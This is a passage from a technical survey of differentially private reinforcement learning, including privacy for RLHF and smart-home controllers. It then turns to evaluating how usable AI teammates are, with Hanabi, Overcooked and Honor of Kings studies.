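The plain definition of differential privacy requires all of a reinforcement-learning agent's outputs to stay nearly the same when one user is replaced with another. Those outputs include the agent's actions. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (He and Zhou, 2026) explains that replacing a user naturally changes the actions the agent recommends to that user, which the definition forbids.

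Suppose a controller should heat the house if the resident is in and leave the boiler off if she is out, and both are equally likely. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, it can do no better than heat with probability 52.5% when she is in and 47.5% when she is out. It makes the wrong choice on 47.5% of mornings, however long it trains, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of mornings. Shariff and Sheffet proved in 2018 that regret grows this way in general, even when each user needs only one decision.

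Vietri, Balle and colleagues (2020), in *Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees*, therefore use joint differential privacy, which leaves out the actions that a user receives herself. If $U$ and $U'$ are two sequences of users that differ only in user $k$, the requirement is

$$\Pr[M_{-k}(U) \in E] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M_{-k}(U') \in E]$$

where $M_{-k}$ is everything the agent outputs except its actions for user $k$. The controller can now respond fully to whether she is in. Other users learn little about her from their own actions or from the final policy, even if they all pool what they know.

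Users can defeat some kinds of protection by pooling what they are shown. Suppose the company publishes a running total of the households that were empty on Tuesday, and disguises it by adding the same random number each time. If the households just before and just after hers subtract one total from the other, the random number cancels out. After allowing for their own data, they know whether she was out. Vietri and colleagues use this example to explain why their definition covers earlier users as well as later ones.

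Joint privacy has two gaps that matter for a heating controller. He and Zhou note that it protects a user only if she does not disclose her own actions, but people outside can tell from a boiler's flue when it is running. The company also still holds the raw data. Garcelon, Pike-Burke and colleagues (2020), in *Local Differential Privacy for Regret Minimization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it could use this data to train other algorithms with no privacy protection. Even an honest company can let data leak. Richard (2026), in *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy*, cites the 2015 hack of the dating service Ashley Madison, which exposed 32 million users, and the accidental publication of part of the UK Biobank's health data. The Biobank had removed names and addresses, but journalists could still identify some participants.

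Local differential privacy removes the need to trust the company. The company sends its current policy to the household, whose device runs it on the true readings. At the end of the episode the device sends back a noisy message $M(X)$ about what happened, the trajectory $X$. For any two trajectories $X$ and $X'$,

$$\Pr[M(X) \in E] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X') \in E]$$

The actions can depend on whether the resident is in because that information never leaves the house. In Garcelon and colleagues' method, the device sends noisy counts of how often each situation, action and change of situation occurred. Adding noise to every step of the trajectory would not work well, because a record in which the room jumps from 15 degrees to 22 and back to 14 is useless for learning how fast the room warms.

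A compromise between the central and local approaches is to have an intermediary shuffle users' messages before the company sees them. *Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration itself is Joint Differentially Private* (2026) describes this as requiring less trust than the central approach and reducing performance less than the local one.

### How a private algorithm learns from noisy counts

Vietri and colleagues' algorithm, PUCB (private upper confidence bound), lets an agent learn under joint privacy. Each user takes part in one episode of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so the total reward for an episode is at most $H$.

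For every state $s$, action $a$ and step $h$, the agent counts how often it has taken the action there, how much reward it received, and how often each next state $s'$ followed. It plans using only noisy versions of these counts, $\tilde n$, $\tilde r$ and $\tilde m$. Adding fresh noise to the total after every user would quickly weaken the privacy protection, so the counters add noise to sums over blocks of one, two, four, eight users and so on. Each user belongs to only one block of each size, and any running total is the sum of a few blocks.

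There are more than $S^2AH$ counters, but a user passes through only $H$ steps and can therefore change only a few of them. This lets the algorithm give each counter a privacy parameter of $\varepsilon/(3H)$. With high probability, every count is then within

$$E_\varepsilon = \frac{3H}{\varepsilon}\,\log\!\left(\frac{2SAH + S^2AH}{\beta'}\right)\log(T)^{5/2}$$

of the truth, where $T$ is the number of episodes and $\beta'$ is a small allowed probability of failure.

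Next, the agent estimates how good each action is and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Exploring agents commonly do this, because an action they have seldom tried may be better than it looks. PUCB widens the usual bonus to allow for the noise:

$$\text{bonus} = (H+1)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(T/\beta')}{\max(\tilde n - E_\varepsilon,\,1)}} \;+\; (1+SH)\left(\frac{3E_\varepsilon}{\tilde n} + \frac{2E_\varepsilon^2}{\tilde n^2}\right)$$

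The square root covers ordinary sampling error, and the rest covers the privacy noise. If $\tilde n$ is below $2E_\varepsilon$, the count is too unreliable to use and the bonus is simply $H$. Working backwards from the last step, the agent computes

$$\tilde Q^+(s,a,h) = \min\left\{H,\; \frac{\tilde r + \sum_{s'} \tilde V_{h+1}(s')\,\tilde m(s')}{\tilde n} + \text{bonus}\right\}$$

where $\tilde V_{h+1}(s')$ is the highest such value in the next state. It then takes the action with the highest $\tilde Q^+$ in the user's true state.

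The privacy proof treats the noisy counts as public, because they are differentially private in the standard sense. Each user's actions depend only on these counts and her own state, and her state affects other users' actions only through later noisy counts.

With many visits, a hundredfold increase in $\tilde n$ divides the sampling part of the bonus by about 10 and the main privacy part by 100. Privacy noise therefore matters less in situations that occur often, but the number of visits required can be very large. In a problem with six states, two actions, 20 steps and 50,000 episodes, with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a $\beta'$ of 0.1, the formula gives an $E_\varepsilon$ of about 228,000. No count could reach the threshold of $2E_\varepsilon$, so every bonus would stay at its maximum and the agent would learn nothing. With a million episodes, the threshold would be about 840,000 visits.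 These constants come from a conservative proof, and smaller ones might work in practice, but a guarantee for very large numbers of users doesn't ensure that the method works for a small company.

### What privacy costs in regret

Vietri and colleagues bound PUCB's regret over $K$ episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms, by

$$H^2\sqrt{SAK} + \frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon}$$

The square-root term is the regret from learning without privacy. The term with $\varepsilon$ is the extra regret that privacy adds, and it hardly grows with the number of episodes. A proven lower bound also shows that every jointly private algorithm has regret of at least about $\sqrt{HSAK} + SAH/\varepsilon$ on some problem.

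The published upper bound for PUCB is probably too low. *Differentially Private Regret Minimization in Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2021) finds gaps in the analysis and argues that the square-root term needs another factor of $\sqrt{S}$. Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Near-Optimal Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning*, later reached the best possible rate for that term. They used a bonus that shrinks when the estimated values of the next states vary little, and adjusted the noisy counts so that they still form valid probabilities.

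Under local privacy, the extra regret keeps growing. The table gives the main results, again without constants and logarithms. The rows are not exactly comparable because the local lower bounds are for small $\varepsilon$, and both Garcelon et al. and Richard assume that the dynamics are the same at every step of an episode.

| Kind of privacy | Source | Bound on regret | Growth of the privacy cost with $K$ |
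|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, upper bound | Qiao and Wang | $\sqrt{SAH^3K} + S^2AH^3/\varepsilon$ | Logarithmic at most |
| Joint, lower bound | Vietri and colleagues | $\sqrt{HSAK} + SAH/\varepsilon$ | Logarithmic at most |
| Local, upper bound | Qiao and Wang | $\sqrt{SAH^3K} + S^2AH^3\sqrt{K}/\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt{K}$ |
| Local, lower bound | Garcelon and colleagues | $H\sqrt{SAK}/\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt{K}$ |
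| Local, upper bound for small $\varepsilon$ | Richard | $H^2S^2\sqrt{AK}/\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt{K}$ |
| Local, lower bound for small $\varepsilon$ | Richard | $HS\sqrt{AK}/\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt{K}$ |

If the company grows from 10,000 households to a million, with one episode each, the total performance loss from joint privacy stays about the same, so the loss per household falls to about a hundredth of what it was. With local privacy, the total loss grows tenfold, so the loss per household falls only to a tenth.

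Richard's bounds also explain why hiding the state makes learning so much harder. In his method for problems with a single decision, the device sends one bit for every possible state. The bit for the household's state is 1 with probability one half if the household got a reward there. Every other bit is 1 with probability $1/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, which is 47.5% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The company has to detect the difference between 50% and 47.5% without knowing which state any household was in.

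For small $\varepsilon$, this raises the regret by a factor of about $\sqrt{S}/\varepsilon$ over learning without privacy. With 100 states and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the factor is about 100, and the company would need about 10,000 times as many households to reach the same average regret. The lower bound shows that no method can avoid this increase in the worst case. For longer episodes, a gap of about $HS$ remains between Richard's upper and lower bounds.

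Qiao and Wang's simulation is consistent with this. Their agent had to reach the far end of a row of six states by choosing left or right, over 50,000 episodes of 20 steps each. Joint privacy added a small, roughly constant amount of regret. With local privacy, the agent took much longer to find a nearly optimal policy, and the added regret stayed high.

All of these results are for problems small enough to list every state in a table, which a controller that uses a neural network cannot do. He and Zhou give the first guarantee for learning with general classes of value functions. Their agent picks a value function at random only once per batch of users, with better-scoring functions more likely. Each update reuses earlier users' data and weakens their privacy, so larger batches protect them better but leave the agent acting on an outdated policy for longer.

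With the best batch size, the performance loss from privacy grows with the number of episodes $K$ as $K^{3/5}$, faster than the ordinary $\sqrt{K}$. At 100,000 episodes, $K^{3/5}$ is 1,000 and $\sqrt{K}$ is 316. The guarantee therefore does not imply that the loss from privacy becomes negligible in this setting as the number of users rises. He and Zhou tested the method only in a small simulation, and scoring every candidate function would be impractical for a large network.

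Researchers disagree about whether privacy increases regret less in a middle case, where transitions and rewards are linear in known features. Sahu (2025), in *Towards Optimal Differentially Private Regret Bounds in Linear MDPs*, claims that privacy adds almost nothing to regret in this case. The argument relies on updating the policy only when a matrix that summarises the data has grown enough, which happens rarely. He and Zhou object that the matrix needs noise too, and a noisy matrix does not grow as steadily as the proof requires. The claim is therefore unproven, though it may still be true.

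Some agents may need less added noise than these methods use, because they already randomise their estimates to explore. One such algorithm is itself joint differentially private, according to the title of *Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration itself is Joint Differentially Private*.

### Who bears the cost

The noise in a single count shows how losses are distributed among users, which regret does not show because it adds up the losses of all users. Suppose each user visits a situation once, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and the company needs the total only once. With central noise, the company adds one random number to the total. With local noise, each user adds a random number, and the standard deviation of the combined noise grows with the square root of the number of users.

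| Visits | Central noise | Share of the visits | Local noise | Share of the visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 14% | 141 | 141% |
| 10,000 | 14 | 0.14% | 1,414 | 14% |

When the number of visits grows a hundredfold, central noise becomes a hundred times smaller relative to the total, but local noise becomes only ten times smaller. With 100 visits, the total under local noise is too noisy to be useful.

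The local figures assume that everyone who reports was in the situation. In practice, users who were not must send noise too, or their silence would reveal that they were not. If only 100 of 10,000 households heat a bedroom at three in the morning because somebody is ill, the local noise is still 1,414, fourteen times the number the company wants to measure, while the central noise remains 14.

The loss in performance therefore falls on rare situations and small groups. In PUCB, for example, if a count is below the threshold, every action gets the largest possible bonus, so the agent has no good basis for choosing between them. The controller would in effect keep experimenting on families with an ill person at home after it had learned to serve office workers well. Average regret might still be very low, because there are so many more office workers.

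Longer episodes make matters worse because Qiao and Wang's local method adds noise of scale $3H/\varepsilon$ to each count, where $H$ is the number of decisions in an episode. For a day of 96 quarter-hour decisions and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the noise added to each count from each household has a standard deviation of about 4,070.

These calculations also treat each episode as a different user. A household that takes part every day of a 180-day winter contributes 180 episodes. Vietri and colleagues mention that a bound for groups of records covers returning users, but this bound multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the number of records. A daily $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 becomes 18 for the winter, which allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of about 65 million. To protect the whole winter at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the company would have to add far more noise.

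### Learning from people's preferences

When developers train a language model on human feedback, each training record contains a user's prompt, two answers and the user's choice between them. Many privacy methods protect only the choice. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, argue that this suits paid annotators but not users. They give the example of a 35-year-old engineer in the Bay Area who describes his early Parkinson's disease and asks about changing his medication. His prompt could identify him whichever answer he prefers.

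Cho and Sun protect the entire record, but add noise at only one stage. They first train a reward model on the preferences under differential privacy. Anything computed from a private result without another look at the data is also private, so the developers can then use the reward model as often as they like. The ideal policy for a prompt $x$ changes a reference model $\pi_0$ according to the learned reward $\hat r$:

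$$\pi(a|x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a|x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,\hat r(x,a)\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets how far the policy may move from the reference model. In the experiment with a language model, the private reward model ranks several answers that the reference model has written.

This arrangement limits the damage from noise. A reward model ruined by noise may choose a poor answer, but only from those the reference model would have written anyway. Noise in the language model's own training could make all its answers worse.

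Cho and Sun prove that privacy adds a separate term to the policy's error, and that no method can do much better for certain combinations of sample size and $\varepsilon$. They tested their method on Gemma-2B-IT, a small language model, using a public set of preferences from Anthropic, and it did better than earlier private methods at every level of protection they tried. This result does not show that private training performs nearly as well as ordinary training. The privacy guarantee covers only the preference records, not the text used to train the reference model.

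### Advice that people may ignore

Sometimes the agent only gives advice. An energy company might recommend 18 degrees on a winter evening, but some residents will set 20. To give good advice, the company has to learn from records of what residents do after each recommendation, and those records are private.

Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, assume that a trusted cloud holds the records. When the recommending agent queries the cloud about a piece of advice, the cloud draws some past responses at random and adds noise to each. The agent rounds each noisy response to the nearest possible action. Because the noise distribution is known, the agent can correct for the resulting errors on average.

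Suppose there are two settings, with losses of 0 and 1, and the noise swaps them in a quarter of responses. The agent counts a reported 0-loss setting as $-0.5$ and a reported 1-loss setting as $1.5$. If the resident chose the 0-loss setting, the average counted loss is $0.75 \times (-0.5) + 0.25 \times 1.5 = 0$. If the resident chose the other setting, it is 1, so the average matches the true loss in both cases. The correction removes the bias but doubles the range of the numbers, so the agent needs about four times as many responses for the same guaranteed accuracy.

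For a piece of advice with $N$ past records, $B$ responses per query and $T$ queries in all, each record has a privacy parameter of

$$\varepsilon_T = BT\,\log\!\left(1 + \frac{e^{\varepsilon_0}-1}{N}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the parameter for a single noisy response. With an $\varepsilon_0$ of 1 and 1,000 responses in total, $\varepsilon_T$ is 0.17 if there are 10,000 records but 17 if there are only 100. Small groups lose again, this time through weaker protection. The formula allows for the possibility that every query concerns the same advice, so the actual protection may be better.

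If the company knows an upper limit on how often people ignore advice, it can rule out some recommendations before using any private records. Ma and colleagues tested the method in a simulated car that follows another, using made-up driver responses. It chose better advice than a method that assumed drivers would comply. It is still unclear how well the method would work with real drivers, especially as the theory assumes that their responses to each recommendation do not change.

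### Protecting a single household

Differential privacy hides one person's data among the data of many people. A controller trained for one household has no other households' data to hide among, and it is supposed to adapt its behaviour to that household's habits, so protecting the household's privacy requires other methods.

Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, consider a kitchen robot that learns how each user likes dinner. Anyone who can run the personalised policy can watch what it cooks. Their method, PRoP, gives every user a key, such as a password. A small network turns the key into a list of numbers $\delta_i$, which rescales the signals inside the robot's policy network:

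$$z_{i+1} = f\big(W_i\,\text{diag}(\delta_i)\,z_i + b_i\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the list of signals entering layer $i$, $W_i$ and $b_i$ are the layer's learned weights, and $f$ is a fixed function. Training rewards both the user's preferred behaviour with the right key and the robot's original behaviour with a wrong key or none. The policy keeps its original structure, and several users can share one network.

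Christie and colleagues report that PRoP worked better than earlier methods that encode the user's identity, in tests that included robot arms, reinforcement learning and image classification. They rejected full encryption because it made the network up to ten million times slower in their tests, enough to turn a one-millisecond decision into one that takes nearly three hours. However, PRoP only imitates encryption. It has been tested with wrong keys, but there is no proof that it would stop an attacker who studies the weights. It also doesn't hide the system's behaviour from someone who can see it.

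*adaPARL* deals with an observer who sees the actions. In its setting, a device in the home reads the sensors and chooses an action, and a cloud service sees only the sequence of actions. The method measures leakage by the mutual information $I_\pi(a;s)$ between the private state and the action, which is how much seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other. As long as this stays below a limit $\lambda_t$, the agent gets its ordinary reward $r$. Above the limit, it gets

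$$(1-\zeta_t)\,r - \zeta_t\,I_\pi(a;s)$$

where $\zeta_t$ sets the balance between usefulness and privacy.

The boiler is off on 90% of mornings when the residents are out and 20% when they are in, which reveals about 0.33 bits a morning of the burglar's initial 0.88 bits of uncertainty. If the controller changed these rates to 60% and 40%, the leak would fall to 0.02 bits, and seeing a cold flue one morning would raise the burglar's estimate that the residents are out from 30% to only 39%. But the boiler would be off twice as often when somebody was at home.

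Because protecting privacy reduces usefulness more for some people than for others, *adaPARL* adjusts the limit to each person. When someone's habits keep changing, the agent has more difficulty learning them, so its actions reveal that person's state more slowly and may need less correction. In a simulated smart home, the method improved usefulness by 57% over the baseline and by 43% over adding random actions, while reducing the leak by 23% on average. In a virtual reality classroom test, it cut the leak to 44% before usefulness fell by 15%.

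These gains do not amount to differential privacy. Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even if a rare action completely reveals someone's private information. The penalty also measures only one state and one action at a time, so small leaks can add up for an observer who combines them, such as a burglar who watches a house for several weeks.

### Hiding the goal

An agent can also behave ambiguously, so that an observer cannot tell what it is trying to achieve. According to *adaPARL*, Liu and colleagues designed two ways to make an agent's reward function hard to infer, both based on dissimulation (hiding the truth), and tested them by computer and on people.

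Suppose a visitor is watching a household robot that may be fetching laundry from the kitchen or medicine from the bathroom. The direct routes take 10 steps and separate after two, so the visitor soon knows where the robot is going. If the robot instead takes a 12-step route to either room, the routes separate only after eight steps. The trip is two steps longer, but the visitor learns nothing about the robot's goal during the first eight. More generally, an agent can estimate how likely an observer would think each possible goal is, and prefer actions that keep those probabilities roughly equal without losing too much reward.

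This protects something that differential privacy may leave exposed. Prakash and colleagues' attack suggested that a robot trained with privacy noise may still go straight to the medicine cabinet.

Ambiguity, however, guarantees no limit on how much an observer can learn. It works against a visitor who considers the goals the designer had in mind and reasons as the designer expected. But a visitor who watches until the robot opens the cabinet learns the goal, and one who has seen it make the trip every evening at eight can infer the goal earlier.

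## How can we tell whether people can use the agent?

A robot that takes a roundabout route to hide its destination from a visitor may also confuse the resident who is waiting for her medicine. We can't tell from the robot's policy whether she will tolerate this, so we have to watch people use the robot and ask them about it. ISO's definition of usability covers three things: whether users reach their goals, what resources they use to do so, and how satisfied they are.

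### Measuring success, effort and satisfaction

When a person and an agent work together, effectiveness means how well they succeed together. A laundry robot can receive its full reward for every basket it delivers even if the resident has to rewash half the clothes. The joint result also needs a baseline, such as what the resident achieves alone, with another person or with a simpler machine.

Researchers can measure efficiency by timing the task and counting how often the person corrects the agent. Suppose a resident corrects her heating controller ten times in its first week and once in its tenth. The controller may have learned what she wants, or she may have given up on it and started using an electric heater instead. A count of corrections therefore means little unless the researchers also check whether she still relies on the system.

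Neither measure shows how hard the work felt. The usual instrument for this is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the person rates six sources of workload from 0 to 100. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs of sources, she picks the one that contributed more to her workload. The number of times she picks a source is its weight.

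| Source of workload | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 2 |
| Performance (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 30 | 2 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Frustration | 80 | 4 |

The score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. In this made-up example it is $920/15 \approx 61$. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average, which is 48 here, so readers need to know which version a study used. A low score can mislead, because people who stop trying have little to do.

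The System Usability Scale, which John Brooke devised, asks about the system as a whole. It has ten statements, alternately favourable and unfavourable, and the person answers each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). If $x_i$ is the answer to statement $i$, the score is

$$\text{SUS} = 2.5\left[\sum_{i \text{ odd}} (x_i - 1) + \sum_{i \text{ even}} (5 - x_i)\right]$$

Someone who rates every favourable statement 4 and every unfavourable one 2 produces a score of 75. The score is not a percentage, and someone who answers 3 throughout still produces a 50.

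The scale suits a learning agent less well than a fixed product. Respondents rate whether they would like to use the system frequently, but people hardly ever touch a good heating controller. They also rate how confident they felt, and they may well feel confident while misunderstanding what the controller does. A score from the first week may also no longer apply in the tenth, after the controller has changed its policy.

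### Two Hanabi partners with similar scores

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They try to build five piles, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrongly played cards end the game, and a perfect score is 25.

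Agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves can develop private codes. Some learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess. A method called Other-Play tries to prevent such codes, so that an agent can cooperate with partners it has never met.

In 2021, Siu, Peña and colleagues compared a learned Other-Play agent with SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. They expected people to score higher with the learned agent and to prefer it. Each of the 29 participants played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. The order varied, and participants did not know which agent was which. They rated the play after every game and compared the two agents directly at the end.

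The scores did not differ significantly between the agents ($p = 0.709$), but they varied too widely to prove that the agents were equally good. For ten participants, the three-game totals with the two agents differed by at least 17 points. Still, the data gave no reason to think that Other-Play was the weaker partner.

Participants nevertheless favoured SmartBot on every direct comparison except mental workload. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better, and thought it was more reliable and the better player. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play and scored far more with it over three games (57, 68 and 70) than with SmartBot (28, 48 and 35). Even they chose the most extreme answer available in favour of SmartBot.

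The difference was larger among experienced participants. The 19 who rated themselves as experienced judged Other-Play more harshly than the ten novices did, while the two groups' ratings of SmartBot did not differ significantly. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which they cannot do with an unpredictable partner.

A low workload rating can mean that people have given up on the agent. Participants were split on the workload question, and comments indicated that Other-Play often demanded little thought for this reason. After it ignored several hints, one participant said, "I don't know what the point is." The researchers also gave participants the NASA-TLX but left out its results for lack of space.

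This small study tested one learned agent with mostly experienced players. It showed that people can dislike a partner they score well with, but not whether they would dislike every learned partner.

### What predicts a good rating?

In a larger experiment, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people each play with two of eight agents. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest teamwork ratings. In its basic form, this method teaches an agent to act on what the cards and hints literally show, without assuming that the partner shares a code. Each more advanced version assumes that the partner plays like the version before it.

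Participants in the later study gave Other-Play and SmartBot similar teamwork ratings. Siu and colleagues consider this consistent with the 2021 study, although participants in that study clearly preferred SmartBot. A different mix of players could explain the change, since novices in the 2021 study also rated the two agents alike.

The team's score only weakly predicted how its human member rated the teamwork. If we exclude an agent that moved at random, the correlation between score and rating was 0.20, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. The variety of an agent's actions predicted ratings somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.30. An agent's average score with unrelated artificial partners barely predicted ratings (0.05), even though researchers had often assumed that agents that scored well with such partners would suit people.

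Participants could press a button whenever a move looked questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed a played card, the agent had enough information to know that the card was unplayable. Discarding a card that is known to be playable is another obvious mistake. In the researchers' regression, an increase of one percentage point in such discards was associated with a drop of 9 points on the 35-point teamwork rating.

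That estimate should be treated with caution. In the tests without people, no agent except the random one made this mistake more than about 0.5% of the time, so a full percentage point lies outside the observed range. The measures taken without people also vary across only eight agents, regardless of how many participants played with them. A designer could still use the result by penalising moves that look senseless to a partner. This might sometimes remove a brilliant move that only looks like a mistake, and the researchers suggest explaining such moves in advance as an alternative.

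Neither experiment included a human partner for comparison. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) does. It develops questionnaires on how cooperative a partner seems and how far people feel part of a team, using data from 409 participants in three studies. In one, 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent, and an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. The human partner matters because a low rating for an agent may reflect frustration with the game itself. Pairs of people average only 17 points on one online platform, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

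### Cooking with strangers

Training an agent with copies of itself works well in competitive games, as KataGo's victories over human professionals show. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why it can fail in cooperative ones. In a competitive game, if an agent plans for a perfect opponent, the opponent's mistakes can only help it. In one of their examples, the agent plans for 3 points and gets 7. In a cooperative game, an agent that plans for a perfect partner may choose a plan worth 8 points and get only 1 because the partner does something else.

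The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it. Some agents trained with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents. Another agent trained with a model of human play, which the researchers made by recording pairs of people and teaching a network to imitate them. They had only 12 to 17 usable recordings for each kitchen.

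Sixty people then played in five kitchens, and each person played with one type of agent. Teams with the agent trained on the human model scored significantly higher overall than teams with either of the others. They did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

The failures were easy to recognise. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained without human data would only go round in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the agent had learned to use only the top pot, so it waited for soup from that pot while its partner filled the bottom one.

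The result could mean that an agent needs data about people, or only that it needs practice with partners unlike itself. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely but could not rule it out. Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues gave it considerable support in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, and saved every agent at the beginning, middle and end of its training. A new agent then practised with all 96 saved partners. Because the 32 agents had developed different habits and their early versions were clumsy, the new agent had to adapt to many styles and levels of skill.

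In a study with 114 participants, this agent delivered more soup with people than any of the other agents, including one trained on a model of human play. Participants also preferred it to all the others. One participant noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant moved.

Without the clumsy early versions of the partners, the average number of deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a simulated person and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that acted at random. Adding partners with different kinds of neural network brought no further improvement.

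Strouse and colleagues found a pattern similar to the one in Hanabi. People preferred the agent trained on human play to the one trained in an ordinary population, although the two did not differ significantly in deliveries. Measuring only deliveries would have missed this preference.

Training with varied partners prepares an agent only for the kinds of differences found among those partners. All 32 agents in the pool had trained for the same reward, so it included no partners with other goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method adds onions anyway, which produces a worthless mixture. The 2023 paper proposes including partners with such preferences in training, even when the preferences lower the score.

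*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) varies the conventions that partners follow. In a test with 25 people in Overcooked's ring-shaped kitchen, its agent, CoMeDi, was the only one of four to score above the average for play with an expert human partner. This is weak evidence because the result barely reached significance ($p = 0.045$) and the test compared several agents. *CooT* (2025), which also uses Overcooked, studies agents that adapt to a new partner during play, and had people try seven agents in each of three kitchens.

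### Rewarding an agent for what it adds

These agents all maximise a shared score, but a player may also want to do something memorable herself. For *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 30 experienced players of Honor of Kings, a five-against-five online game, what they wanted from a match. A high personal performance score received more votes than winning. Players also wanted highlights, a large part in the action, and more resources.

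When Gao and colleagues added a reward for these human goals to the agent's own reward, the agent followed its human partner around for the whole match. The player's personal results improved, but the team won far less often. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which gave the agent credit for things the player achieved without its help.

Their alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain, first establishes a baseline. This is what people achieve when they play with the original agent, not what they achieve alone. If $G^H$ is the return on the human goals, $\pi_H$ the person's policy, $\pi_0$ the original agent's policy and $\pi_\theta$ the policy in training, the gain from action $a$ in state $s$ is

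$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\pi_H}\left[G^H \,|\, s,a\right] - V_H^{\pi_0,\pi_H}(s)$$

The second term is the baseline, which a separate network learns to estimate. It stays fixed while the agent learns to help.

Suppose the baseline in some situation is 5, and three equally likely actions by the agent would lead the player to 4, 6 or 8. The gains are -1, 1 and 3. The method drops the first action from the human part of the update because it doesn't help. It then compares the others with the average positive gain, which is 2, so they get advantages of -1 and +1. The agent combines these with the usual advantage for winning:

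$$A(s,a) + \alpha\,\hat{A}_H(s,a)$$

where $\hat{A}_H$ is the human advantage and $\alpha$ its weight, which the researchers set to 2. Half of the training matches had no simulated person in them, so that the agent would not forget how to win.

Fifteen players from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30% then played 20 matches each, without knowing which type of agent was on their team. The table gives their results with the original agent and with the retrained one.

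| Measure | Top 1%, original → retrained | Top 30%, original → retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% → 46.7% | 34% → 30% |
| Personal performance score | 8.86 → 10.28 | 7.44 → 9.1 |
| Highlights | 0.53 → 0.87 | 0.37 → 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 → 0.58 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.3 → 6.28 | 4.98 → 5.8 |

The weaker group did better on all four human goals with the retrained agent than the stronger group had done with the original agent. Participants also rated the retrained agent higher for reasonable behaviour, helpfulness, gaming experience and overall preference. One said it "frequently helps me do what I want to do".

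The team's win rate was 4 to 5 percentage points lower. If the matches were divided evenly, each win rate is based on 150 matches, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. However, the team also won slightly less often in simulations with 10,000 matches for each agent, so the decrease is probably real. Gao and colleagues describe a switch that makes the agent help only while its team's prospects are good enough, with a threshold that depends on how much the player cares about winning.

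The designer has to supply the human goals, because the method does not discover them. For a game, the designer can learn these goals fairly easily by surveying players. It would be harder to write a reward for what a resident recovering from an operation wants from a household robot, especially if she would rather do some of the chores herself.

### Can a simulated user stand in for a real one?

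Gao and colleagues trained their agent with a simulated player because learning takes far more matches than people would play. Most methods that learn from human feedback also rely on some model of people. In a common one, the Boltzmann distribution, a person usually chooses the better option but makes random mistakes, which become rarer as the difference between the options grows. Guan and colleagues used the same kind of formula to turn differences in softness into probabilities.

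In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that such models are too simple and that a model of human feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic. A novice may be unable to demonstrate a task that she can judge well. A doctor may assess a machine's advice more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. People also get tired, lose interest, and learn how the agent works.

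A test with a simulated user whose errors are random would make the learning method look better than it is. A heating controller can overcome a resident's random mistakes by asking her the same question a hundred times, because the majority of her answers will almost certainly be right. But if she always gives too much weight to the last hour of the night, repeating the question will only make the controller more certain of the wrong conclusion.

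*B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, goes further by simulating users who make mistakes, skip some comparisons or give more weight to recent events. Lindner and El-Assady welcome this but point out that the simulations were not based on human data or research on cognitive biases. They also concede that realistic models will make learning harder. They present an argument and a list of research questions, but no experiment showing how large the resulting errors are.

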